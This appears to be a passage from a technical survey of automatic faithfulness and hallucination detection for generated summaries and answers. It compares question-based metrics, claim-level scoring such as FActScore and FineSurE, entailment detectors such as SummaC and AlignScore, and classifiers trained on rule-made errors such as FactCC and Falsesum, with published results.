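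Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that such failures are common. They tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on three sets of summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong. Their baseline was exact matching, which flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun that does not occur in the source. The F1 scores below measure how well each method finds unfaithful phrases, counting only phrases that both question-based metrics evaluated.

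| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/Daily Mail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The main cause was errors that the questions inherited from the summaries. In the XSum part of CLIFF, 93% of the questions QAFactEval generated from unfaithful summaries repeated unsupported material. Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be too vague. For a summary that mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, the question "Where was there heavy rain?" had several correct answers in the article, so a model could reasonably have answered "Norfolk and Lincolnshire".

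Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions themselves, in short, medium and long versions, but no length located errors better than automatically generated questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but that requires knowing in advance which phrases are wrong. About a quarter of the wrong words were also outside the names and noun phrases that these metrics ask about.

This objection applies more to locating errors than to detecting them. A question can inherit an error only from a summary that contains one, so rejecting the answer still correctly lowers that summary's score. On GD21, both metrics beat the baselines at judging whole summaries. Kamoi and colleagues still recommend entailment models, arguing that a long question that repeats most of a sentence is a weak entailment test anyway.

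### Verifying each claim

Splitting the output into claims removes the need for questions. The best-known method of this kind is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define the score of a response y as

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) Σ I[a is supported by C]

where A_y is the list of atomic claims in y, C is the knowledge source, and I is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it does not decline to answer. Sentence B, treated as one claim, scores 0, and sentence C scores 1/2.

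Min and colleagues used FActScore to measure factuality, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source, C. The same calculation measures faithfulness if C is the source in the prompt. Both uses assume that whether C supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims are equally important, and that C does not contradict itself.

When people checked biographies written by three systems, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so giving one verdict per sentence loses a lot of information.

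*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru et al., 2024) represents claims as triplets of subject, relation and object. These do not have to match triples from the source, as they do in older overlap metrics. A language model extracts the triplets from the output, and a checker (an entailment model or a general language model) compares each one with the source text. The checker labels each triplet as entailment (supported), contradiction (contradicted) or neutral (unsupported). In B, the triplet (Leeds clinic, patients treated last year, 310) is a contradiction. In C, the triplet for the opening date is an entailment and the one for the charges is neutral. A user can therefore see that B is wrong and that C goes beyond the source, whereas FActScore counts both errors as "not supported".

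Neither method penalises omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, measure omission separately with a list of key facts, short sentences stating what a good summary should contain. People write the list, or a language model extracts it. A language model then labels each summary sentence with a type of error or "no error", and matches key facts to sentences. This gives three scores:

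- faithfulness = sentences without an error / all sentences
- completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts
- conciseness = sentences that match a key fact / all sentences

Suppose the key facts about the clinic are its opening date, its founders, the 4,200 patients and the 310 children, and a summary consists of sentences B and C. Faithfulness is 0/2 because each sentence contains an error. Completeness is 1/4 because only the opening date appears correctly, and conciseness is 1/2. The correct date in C counts toward completeness and conciseness even though C is unfaithful.

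With GPT-4 as the judge, FineSurE had a balanced accuracy of 86.4% on individual sentences from the FRANK dataset. Its correlation with human faithfulness scores for whole summaries was 0.83, about the same as QAFactEval's 0.84. For faithfulness, FineSurE's main advantage is that it identifies the faulty sentence and the type of error.

### What counts as a claim

A precision score depends on its denominator, the number of claims, and the person who designs the splitting step decides what to count.

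The score depends on how large a claim is chosen to be. If "the clinic is in Leeds" counts as a separate claim, the score of sentence B rises from 0/1 to 1/2, although the text is the same. Hu and colleagues compared claim sizes by running seven checkers on the same 2,100 responses and failing any response that contained a bad claim. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels. Checking sentences scored 5 points higher than checking whole responses, and checking triplets scored 10 points higher. But checking short phrases scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped.

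A fixed format can also split claims too finely. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that filling six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into fragments too vague to check. Splitting a claim into only as many facts as it contains avoids this. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also argues against a fixed splitting policy, because some sentences contain many more facts than others.

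Designers must also decide how to treat pronouns. "It treated 310 patients" means little without the sentence before it, so many systems replace "it" with the name, a step called decontextualisation. Suppose nine of an output's ten claims are supported, and one of those nine contains an unclear pronoun. The score is 9/10 if the system restores the name, 8/10 if the checker rejects the unclear claim, and 8/9 if the splitter drops it. The problem seems to be fairly rare with current models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a language model had extracted. Only one claim misstated the original response, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense.

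Designers must also decide how to treat off-topic statements and those that can't usefully be checked, such as opinions. Min and colleagues had annotators label off-topic claims "irrelevant", and the published figures show that these claims still counted in the denominator of the score. Without them, ChatGPT's score would rise from 58% to about 65% and PerplexityAI's from 72% to about 85%. PerplexityAI gains more because it often copied irrelevant search results. Excluding such claims is reasonable if the aim is to count false statements, but it hides the fact that the answers contain off-topic material.

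Claims that are true but trivial cause the opposite problem, because they raise the score. If an output has n claims, of which s are supported, then adding k trivial supported claims changes its precision to

(s + k) / (n + k)

Sentence C starts at 1/2. Adding "the clinic is in Leeds", "the clinic has treated patients" and "the clinic has founders" raises the score to 4/5, and eight such additions raise it to 9/10, but the false impression about charges remains. *Core* (2024) shows that popular metrics of this type give high scores to obvious or repetitive text, and it adds a step that selects informative claims before scoring. This weakness matters most when developers train a model to maximise the score, since the model can learn to pad its answers. Reporting the number of unsupported claims next to the percentage is a simple precaution, because padding with true claims doesn't change that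 number.

### Does splitting make detection more accurate?

Splitting claims clearly gives more detailed results, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in 12 datasets into atomic claims and gave these to ten detectors. A claim passed only if the detector judged every part supported. The table gives the average macro-F1 for five of the detectors.

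| Detector | Original claims | Split claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 85.9 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 86.6 |

Nine detectors' averages rose slightly and GPT-5.2's fell, none by more than 0.5 points. In a separate test, replacing pronouns with what they referred to changed the averages by at most 0.3 points.

*MiniCheck* (2024) had reached a similar result on most of the same datasets. Splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised detectors. Each claim contained only two to four atomic claims, so there was little to separate, but checking them individually multiplied the cost by two to four. *MiniCheck* therefore advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

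Gains can be larger when the detector is weak, like the smaller MiniCheck model that Tamber and colleagues tested, or when the text contains more facts. Hu and colleagues' 10-point gain came from responses that could run to 150 tokens or more. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) explains that a checker may wrongly accept a complex statement that has not been split, because the evidence supports part of it.

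*CREDENCE* (2026) found that splitting sentences into parts helped most on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that often pack two or three facts into a sentence. In one case, the checker reached the correct verdict once it could separately judge the decisive part, which was about the degeneration of certain neurons. The gain depends on how the system combines the verdicts. If one part out of three is contradicted, a majority vote accepts the sentence, but a strict rule rejects it because one contradicted part is enough. *CREDENCE* describes its method as a majority vote in one place and a strict rule in another, so it is unclear which rule produced its results.

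The strict rule can also cause more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported atomic claims, and these errors are independent, a faithful sentence with four claims has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of being wrongly flagged. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight fall in performance after splitting and attributes this to the requirement that the source support every part, including minor parts that are hard to verify.

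Splitting can also lead a checker into side issues. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) broke numerical claims into yes/no questions and found that verification got worse, mainly because some questions drew the model's reasoning away from the figure in dispute. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain why *Distill and Align* and *CREDENCE* point to gains while these two studies point to losses. It found that splitting improved verification when each part came with its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable, but made no difference or did harm when the evidence was coarse or the verdicts were noisy.

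Splitting is therefore probably not worth the extra work when the claim is short and the detector is strong. It is more useful for long answers and when a reader needs to know which claim failed.

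## Detecting inconsistency with an entailment model

However a system divides the output, it can use an entailment model to check whether the source supports each part. The model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the premise "The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019", the hypothesis "The clinic opened before 2020" is an entailment, "The clinic opened in 2021" is a contradiction, and "The clinic is free of charge" is neutral.

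Developers usually start from a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa and train it on hundreds of thousands of human-labelled pairs. The model gives each pair three probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −log P(correct label), which is large when the correct label gets a low probability.

An entailment model can take the source as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. If the source entails the claim, a reader who accepts the source should also accept the claim, which is close to the "according to" test. The model's probability of entailment can therefore serve as a faithfulness score.

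In a faithfulness check, a neutral label counts as an error because it marks a claim that the source does not support, whereas in ordinary inference it only means that the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* and count both neutral and contradicted content as incorrect. A detector that flagged only contradictions would wrongly accept sentence C.

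### An early failure

Falke and colleagues wanted to use entailment models to prevent errors as well as find them. A summariser can produce several candidate summaries of an article, so they used an entailment model to choose among them. They scored each summary sentence by the highest probability that any single article sentence entailed it, then ranked the summaries by their average sentence score.

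They first tried this on 107 news articles for which the five candidates included at least one correct and one incorrect summary. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Choosing with BERT instead reduced this to 28.0%. Two older entailment models, ESIM and InferSent, reduced it only to 39.3% and 38.3%, and two others raised it to 45.8% and 51.4%. Choosing at random gave 50.7%.

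On 100 new articles, ranking by ESIM increased the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. It replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and did the reverse 14 times. A difference of three could easily be chance, but there was clearly no benefit. The researchers did not yet have their BERT model, the most promising candidate, so they did not include it in this test.

In a simpler experiment, the models were given a single source sentence instead of a long article, along with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and had to score the correct one higher. They failed on 32% to 43% of 373 sets, while people failed on 16%. In one set, the source reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary sentence stated that the house "was built for inspection". BERT gave it an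 entailment probability of 96%, only slightly below the 99% it gave the correct sentence. Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on shared words, and that training on other kinds of text had left them poorly suited to news.

### Trained on sentences, applied to documents

Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, proposed another explanation, that the premises in the training data are much shorter than the articles to be checked. Premises average 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MultiNLI, two standard training datasets. Articles average 546 words in one dataset for checking summaries and 738 in another. A model trained on single sentences has not been trained to follow a pronoun from one sentence to the next or combine facts from different paragraphs.

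To get training data with longer premises, they converted multiple-choice reading tests. They used the passage as the premise and combined each question with an answer option to make a hypothesis. For example, "What building were the four captives inside on Tuesday?" and "CNN headquarters" became "The four captives were inside CNN headquarters on Tuesday." The passage does not entail the hypotheses made from wrong options. They then trained RoBERTa on each dataset in turn and tested it on sentences from news summaries.

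| Training data | Average premise | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, tested on whole articles | 22 words | 51.9% |
| MultiNLI, tested on articles split into sentences | 22 words | 69.9% |
| CosmosQA | 75 words | 56.0% |
| DREAM | 110 words | 75.7% |
| MultiRC | 252 words | 82.0% |
| RACE | 271 words | 86.6% |

The model trained on MultiNLI did little better than guessing on whole articles, but splitting the articles added 18 points, and training on long passages added as many as 35. The reading tests differ in size as well as premise length, and RACE is the largest, with about 88,000 questions. Size alone cannot explain the pattern, though, since training on DREAM, which has only 6,000 questions, worked much better than training on CosmosQA, which has 24,000.

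The mismatch does not fully explain the 2019 failure, because Falke and colleagues already compared single sentences. Weak models were probably the larger problem. On the same sentence-ranking task, Mishra and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI chose the correct sentence 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the best model in 2019 and 84% for people.

### Comparing every pair of sentences

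Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, returned to sentence pairs with better entailment models. SummaC is the name of both their detector and the collection of six datasets on which they tested it. The simpler version of the detector, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), needs no training beyond that of the entailment model:

1. Split the source into M sentences and the output into N sentences.
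2. Run the entailment model on every pair, with the source sentence as premise. This gives a matrix of M × N entailment probabilities E_ij.
3. For each output sentence j, keep the highest probability in its column, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these values over the output sentences:

SummaC-ZS = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij

Falke and colleagues used the same formula for ranking. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a summary has two supported sentences and one unsupported one. Given the whole document and the whole summary at once, an entailment model gave a probability of 0.91, so it missed the error. The column maxima were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, and the 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence.

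The matrix for the clinic has three rows and four columns. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Source sentence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2. "Dr Amara Osei founded it with Dr Paul Lindt." | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3. "It treated 4,200 patients last year, and 310 of them were children." | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
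| Highest | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5 for each sentence, the detector would correctly reject B and C but also reject A and D, which are faithful.

Sentence A ("Amara Osei and Paul Lindt set up the Leeds clinic") scores low because no single source sentence entails it. Source sentence 1 mentions the clinic and Leeds but not the founders. Source sentence 2 names the founders but refers to the clinic only as "it", which could mean a restaurant or a charity when the sentence is read alone. Taking the maximum score over individual source sentences doesn't combine their information. Either replacing "it" with "the clinic in Leeds" before the comparison or using the first two sentences together as the premise would fix this.

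Laban and colleagues recognised that a summary sentence may combine several source sentences, so they tried splitting the source into blocks of two sentences. This made almost no difference to their results. Most of their data came from CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which tend to stay close to the article's wording, so combined sentences may matter more elsewhere. Whether fixed blocks keep related sentences together also depends on where the blocks happen to start. If the clinic text had one more sentence at the beginning, its current first two sentences would fall into different blocks.

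### Learning from the whole column

A maximum depends on a single number, so one mistaken high probability is enough to pass an unsupported sentence. The second version of the detector, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column instead. It sorts the probabilities into 50 equal bins and counts how many fall into each. The score of output sentence j is then, in essence, a weighted sum:

score_j = Σ_h w_h × n_hj

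where n_hj is the number of source sentences whose probability falls into bin h, and w_h is the weight of that bin. With only five bins, the column for sentence A would become (2, 1, 0, 0, 0), because two values lie below 0.2 and one lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 summaries, about half of which contained errors introduced by rule. The final score is again the average over output sentences. It is harder to explain than a maximum, because a low score no longer points to one source sentence.

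SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on the six datasets, and SummaC-ZS 72.1%. QuestEval, the best question-based method in the comparison, reached 69.4%, and an entailment model applied to whole documents reached 61.3%. Both versions of SummaC processed more than 430 documents a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

Laban and colleagues attribute the improvement to working with sentences, but their tests show that the improvement depends on the entailment model. The table gives balanced accuracy for models trained on MultiNLI alone and for models trained on MultiNLI with VitaminC, a dataset made from Wikipedia revisions.

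| Entailment model's training data | Whole texts | Sentence pairs, maximum | Sentence pairs, histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 56.4% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| MultiNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

Splitting added 14 points for the first model and nothing for the second, although the histogram still added about two points. VitaminC often pairs a claim with two versions of a sentence, one supporting it and one refuting it. This probably teaches a model to notice small differences instead of relying on shared words, the weakness Falke and colleagues had suspected.

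### Across tasks

All these results came from news summaries. *TRUE* (2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets that also covered dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. It scored each metric by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the metric gives a randomly chosen faithful text a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and calculating AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

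Three methods had nearly the same average AUC. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters, applied to whole texts, scored 81.5%. SummaC-ZS scored 81.4%, and Q², a question-based method that uses an entailment model to compare answers, scored 80.7%. The next best metric scored 72.2%. SummaC's entailment model is far smaller, so splitting the text seems to let a small model perform about as well as a large one.

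The methods made different mistakes. On one set of XSum summaries, the large entailment model had an AUC of 84%, compared with 71% for Q². On DialFact, a dialogue dataset, Q² did better, with 86% compared with 78% for the entailment model. Averaging the scores of all three methods raised the overall AUC to 86.0%, but this requires running all three.

All three methods became less accurate when the source exceeded 200 tokens (words or punctuation marks), even SummaC-ZS, which splits the source to avoid this problem. With a long output, the average can also hide one bad sentence, just as SRLScore's average hid a wrong first name. If nine sentences have maximum scores of 0.98 and the tenth has 0.04, SummaC-ZS gives the output 0.89. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest sentence score instead, though this, as usual, raises more false alarms.

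### AlignScore

AlignScore (2023) also compares parts of the source with single output sentences, but it was trained on much broader data. It is a RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters, trained on 4.7 million examples. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) lists the seven tasks these examples came from: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarisation.

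Every example consists of a context, a claim and a label. Depending on the task, the label is one of three classes (aligned, contradicted or neutral), one of two (aligned or not), or a similarity score between 0 and 1. The model has a separate output layer for each kind of label and shares all its other parameters. For question answering data, one language model first rewrites each question and answer as a statement, and another generates wrong answers.

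To score an output, AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. It then computes

AlignScore = (1/N) Σ_j max_i P(aligned | chunk i, sentence j)

The whole clinic text fits into one chunk, so the model reads "it" together with "The clinic in Leeds". Sentence A is therefore much more likely to get a high score than under SummaC-ZS. The output is still split into single sentences, so a pronoun in the output can be separated from the noun it refers to.

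In longer sources, the evidence for a claim may still be split between two chunks. Descriptions of AlignScore differ on whether its chunks overlap. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) describes sequential chunks that end at sentence boundaries, while *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes overlapping ones. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (Zimin, Shamsutdinova and Andriushchenko, 2025) also uses overlapping chunks for its Russian version. Overlap makes neighbouring sentences more likely to appear together in a chunk, but it cannot help when the pieces of evidence are pages apart.

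AlignScore clearly improved on SummaC. On SummEdits, a set of summaries from ten domains into which a language model had introduced errors, Wang and colleagues measured an AUC of 80.6% for AlignScore and 59.6% for SummaC-Conv. But most of AlignScore's 4.7 million training examples may have been unnecessary. After cleaning the data, Wang and colleagues trained the same type of model on about a tenth as many examples, and its average AUC over three benchmarks was 84.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A DeBERTa model trained only on entailment datasets reached 82.1%.

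Wang and colleagues also found that tiny changes in a claim could greatly change its score. AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains typically reach "2,000 ft", but 0.02 to the same claim without the comma. Converting numbers to a standard form is therefore as useful here as it is for overlap checks.

### Results on newer outputs

SummaC and AlignScore are now mainly of historical interest as measures of detector performance. In 2024, *MiniCheck* tested them on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark made up mostly of claims from more recent language models. AlignScore had a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, SummaC-ZS 67.9% and SummaC-Conv 62.1%, while GPT-4 had 75.3%. SummaC-Conv, the histogram version, no longer outperformed the simpler SummaC-ZS. This may be because Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, whereas *MiniCheck* used the midpoint of the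 score range throughout. It may also be because the histogram weights came from artificial errors in news summaries, which may differ from the errors newer models make.

In the December 2025 comparison by Si and colleagues, AlignScore had the lowest average of the five specialised detectors, and its results varied the most of any detector. Its macro-F1 was 92.2 on Reveal and 86.6 on LFQA, two datasets of answers to search queries, but 45.7 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Its average therefore poorly predicts how it will perform on a particular task, and anyone using it should first test it on their own labelled examples.

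Such models remain in use partly because they are cheap to run. *MiniCheck* reports a cost of $0.20 to check its 13,000 test examples with AlignScore, compared with $107 with GPT-4. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* still uses AlignScore and SummaC-Conv to evaluate generated abstracts of biomedical papers.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) uses an even simpler method to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small entailment model takes the trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis, and the faithfulness score is the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. Like the method that did little better than guessing for Mishra and colleagues, this applies a sentence-level model to a much longer premise, so a low score could reflect the detector's limits as well as errors in the summary.

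### What a single label loses

Most of these detectors label an output as either faithful or unfaithful. *TRUE* argues for two labels because they make datasets with different error categories comparable, and because many users only want to filter out bad outputs. Keeping the categories separate also does little for accuracy. When Laban and colleagues added contradiction probabilities to the entailment probabilities in SummaC-Conv, its balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.0%. With an entailment model trained only on MultiNLI, it rose from 72.6% to 73.0%.

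As with FActScore, though, the user cannot tell an error like B, which needs a different number, from one like C, which needs either another source or a deletion. Having only two labels also means that harmless remarks count as errors. BEGIN, one of the dialogue datasets in *TRUE*, divides neutral replies into hallucinations, off-topic replies and generic ones, but *TRUE* had to count all three as inconsistent. In another of its examples, a chatbot says "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly explains the word "philately". No source could entail the remark about stamps, and a faithfulness check should not cover statements of that kind.

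Si and colleagues also use two labels, explaining that existing datasets share no set of finer categories. A detector with three outputs can still report the probability of contradiction next to its verdict, as *Faithful by Design* does. This works better when the premise includes enough context. If a source gives patient numbers for two different years in separate sentences, a correct figure for one year can look like a contradiction of the other.

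## Training a classifier on errors made by rule

Entailment datasets contain few of the mistakes that summarisers make. A better detector could learn from summaries that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful, but in 2019 no such training set existed. For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues tried to collect labels from crowd workers, who disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable. Falke and colleagues had reached good agreement (0.75 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) only by having 12 people judge each example, which is too expensive for a large dataset. Another obstacle, according to *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024), is that developers of real applications seldom have enough natural errors, even early in a project.

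Kryściński and colleagues therefore made their own training examples by taking sentences from the source, which were certain to be faithful, and using rules to introduce errors. They called the classifier trained on these examples FactCC.

### How FactCC works

The training data comes from news articles in four steps:

1. Pick a random sentence from an article and label it faithful.
2. Translate the sentence into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back into English. This changes the wording but should keep the meaning, so it gives a second faithful example.
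3. Damage each faithful sentence to make unfaithful ones. The rules replace a name with another name from the article, replace a number or date with another from the article, change a pronoun ("his" to "your"), or add or remove "not".
4. Duplicate or delete a few random words in the examples, so that the classifier gets used to clumsy output.

Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail yielded 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them unfaithful. The classifier is BERT, which reads the whole article and the claim as one sequence with a special marker at the start. BERT turns the marker into a vector *h* that can draw on everything in the sequence, and a single added layer converts it into two probabilities:

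P(consistent), P(inconsistent) = softmax(W h)

Training adjusts both W and BERT's parameters. Because the model takes the whole article as input, it can in principle resolve pronouns that are unclear in SummaC's sentence pairs.

The researchers tested FactCC on 503 summary sentences that they had labelled themselves. The sentences came from ten summarisation models.

| Training data for BERT | Balanced accuracy |
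|---|---|
| MNLI (MultiNLI, entailment) | 51.5% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 52.1% |
| FactCC | 74.2% |
| FactCC with spans (FactCCX) | 72.9% |

FactCC's 22-point lead was over weak baselines, which were trained without neutral examples and had to judge claims against whole articles. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) later tested a RoBERTa model on FactCC's labelled sentences, including those from the development set. Trained on MNLI alone, the model scored 57.4% on whole articles and 72.1% when it compared the claim with one article sentence at a time. Adding 100,000 FactCC examples to the training data raised the whole-article score to 73.9%. Much of FactCC's lead therefore probably came from training on long sources.

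FactCCX also marks the passage in the source that should support the claim and the words in the claim that may be wrong. The rules provide these labels without hand annotation, since the software records where each sentence came from and what it changed. When crowd workers saw the marked passages, they took 178 seconds per task instead of 225, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Some of that rise may come from workers following the same suggestions.

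### Errors the rules cannot make

Applied to the clinic text, the rules could produce these "unfaithful" examples:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Number swap | "It treated 310 patients last year, and 310 of them were children." |
| Name swap | "Dr Leeds founded it with Dr Paul Lindt." |
| Negation | "It treated 4,200 patients last year, and 310 of them were not children." |

The number swap replaces 4,200 with 310, the same mistake as in sentence B. A classifier trained on thousands of such swaps has a good chance of catching B. The other two examples are less useful. The name swap is absurd because the rule treats people, places and institutions as interchangeable. The negated sentence is mislabeled, because it is literally true that 3,890 of the patients were not children.

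No rule can produce the invented detail "free of charge" in sentence C, because the swaps use only material from the article and the other rules only change a pronoun, a "not" or a repeated word. Each faithful example restates a single source sentence, so none combines two sentences as A does or subtracts one figure from another as D does. A classifier can therefore do well in training by finding the most similar source sentence and comparing names, numbers and negations, without learning that an unsupported addition is an error.

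A classifier trained on errors made by rule may not even need the source to detect them. Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa to separate faithful from unfaithful FactCC examples using the claim alone. It was right 82% of the time, whereas always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%. FactCC's name swaps can produce phrases that are recognizable as errors without the source, such as "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

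On real summaries, FactCC does better on errors like those it was trained on. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people sort the errors in 2,250 summaries into types. Of the metrics they tested, FactCC was best at detecting wrong participants, actions and circumstances. But it was almost useless for errors in the links between sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, even though its training data included pronoun swaps. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.36 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and only 0.07 on XSum, where many errors add information that isn't in the article. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, it also did better with older summarisers than with pretrained ones, whose mistakes are presumably less like random swaps.

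### Labelling links between words

A text generator's own mistakes should be more realistic than swaps. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained a detector on such mistakes and also made the labels finer. The detector, DAE, judges dependency arcs, the grammatical links between pairs of words. In sentence B, the source supports the link between "treated" and "patients" but not the link between "patients" and "310".

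Labelling arcs by hand would be slow, so the researchers derived the labels from a paraphrasing model. It wrote ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences and ranked them by probability. Goyal and Durrett assumed that the lowest-ranked versions contained errors. For an input sentence x with a known good paraphrase h* and a top-ranked version h₁, each arc in a low-ranked version gets the label

- 1 (supported) if it also occurs in x or h*
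- no label if it occurs in h₁ but not in x or h*
- 0 (unsupported) otherwise

This produced 100,000 sentence pairs with 520,000 labelled arcs. The labels matched the researchers' judgements 82% of the time in a sample of 100 pairs.

DAE rates a sentence by averaging its arc scores. On Falke and colleagues' sentence-ranking test, it chose the correct sentence 83.6% of the time, about as often as people did. The same base model trained on MNLI scored 82.0%, a difference of six of the 373 sets, and the two models tied at 79% on a similar test with paraphrases. Finer labels had a clearer benefit, since the score on Falke's summary test fell to 73.9% when Goyal and Durrett trained on the same paraphrase data with one label per sentence.

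Another version, trained on random word swaps, reached 98.5% accuracy on new swaps but only 71.6% on the paraphraser's output. On correct paraphrases that used synonyms, its accuracy was 29.6%, so it wrongly rejected about 70% of the links.

Another rule can produce unsupported details by deleting words from the source instead of changing the claim. If "with Dr Paul Lindt" is deleted from the clinic text, the text no longer supports what the original sentence about the founders says about Lindt. Adding such examples to the training data raised accuracy on this type of error from 74% to 98%, although the test examples were made in the same way. The researchers did not use the deletion examples to train their final model.

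### Artificial errors compared with real ones

In a follow-up, *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), Goyal and Durrett examined whether artificial errors resemble those that summarisers make. They classified the errors in 100 XSum summaries by BART and in 50 CNN and Daily Mail summaries by ten models, then classified the errors produced by FactCC's rules and those in the low-ranked paraphrases.

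The error distributions differed widely. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors introduced new information. On CNN and Daily Mail, most errors came from garbling an event while shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules produced event errors almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

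The mismatch had a large effect on accuracy. The table gives the balanced accuracy of DAE, trained separately for each news dataset.

| Training errors | Dataset | New artificial errors | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | CNN/Daily Mail | 95.4% | 76.7% |
| FactCC's rules | XSum | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 97.3% | 72.1% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | XSum | 97.1% | 53.0% |

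Both methods were little better than guessing on XSum. On CNN and Daily Mail, training on the paraphraser's errors worked less well than training on the rule-made ones, even though the paraphraser's errors had seemed more realistic. A high score on held-out artificial data is therefore not evidence that a detector works.

Human labels helped far more than artificial errors. DAE reached 78.7% on XSum after training on 2,000 XSum summaries in which annotators had marked the wrong words. The artificial training sets were at least 20 times as large. A classifier given only one label per summary reached 65.6%. But the best detector trained on these labels scored only 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so training on human labels for one kind of summary did not make a detector reliable on another.

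### Falsesum: training a model to make mistakes

Utama and colleagues kept the idea of damaging a good summary but trained a model to do the damage:

1. Software extracts actions and participants from the article and from a journalist's summary sentence.
2. It blanks out some of them in the summary.
3. A T5 model learns to restore the original summary from the blanked version and a shuffled list of the extracted phrases.
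4. To produce an error, the software removes the correct phrases from the list, so the model has to fill the gaps with something else.

A control code selects the type of error. With "intrinsic", the model fills the gaps with phrases from elsewhere in the article. For example, it turned "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." With "extrinsic", it generates new material, so Falsesum could produce a detail like the one in sentence C.

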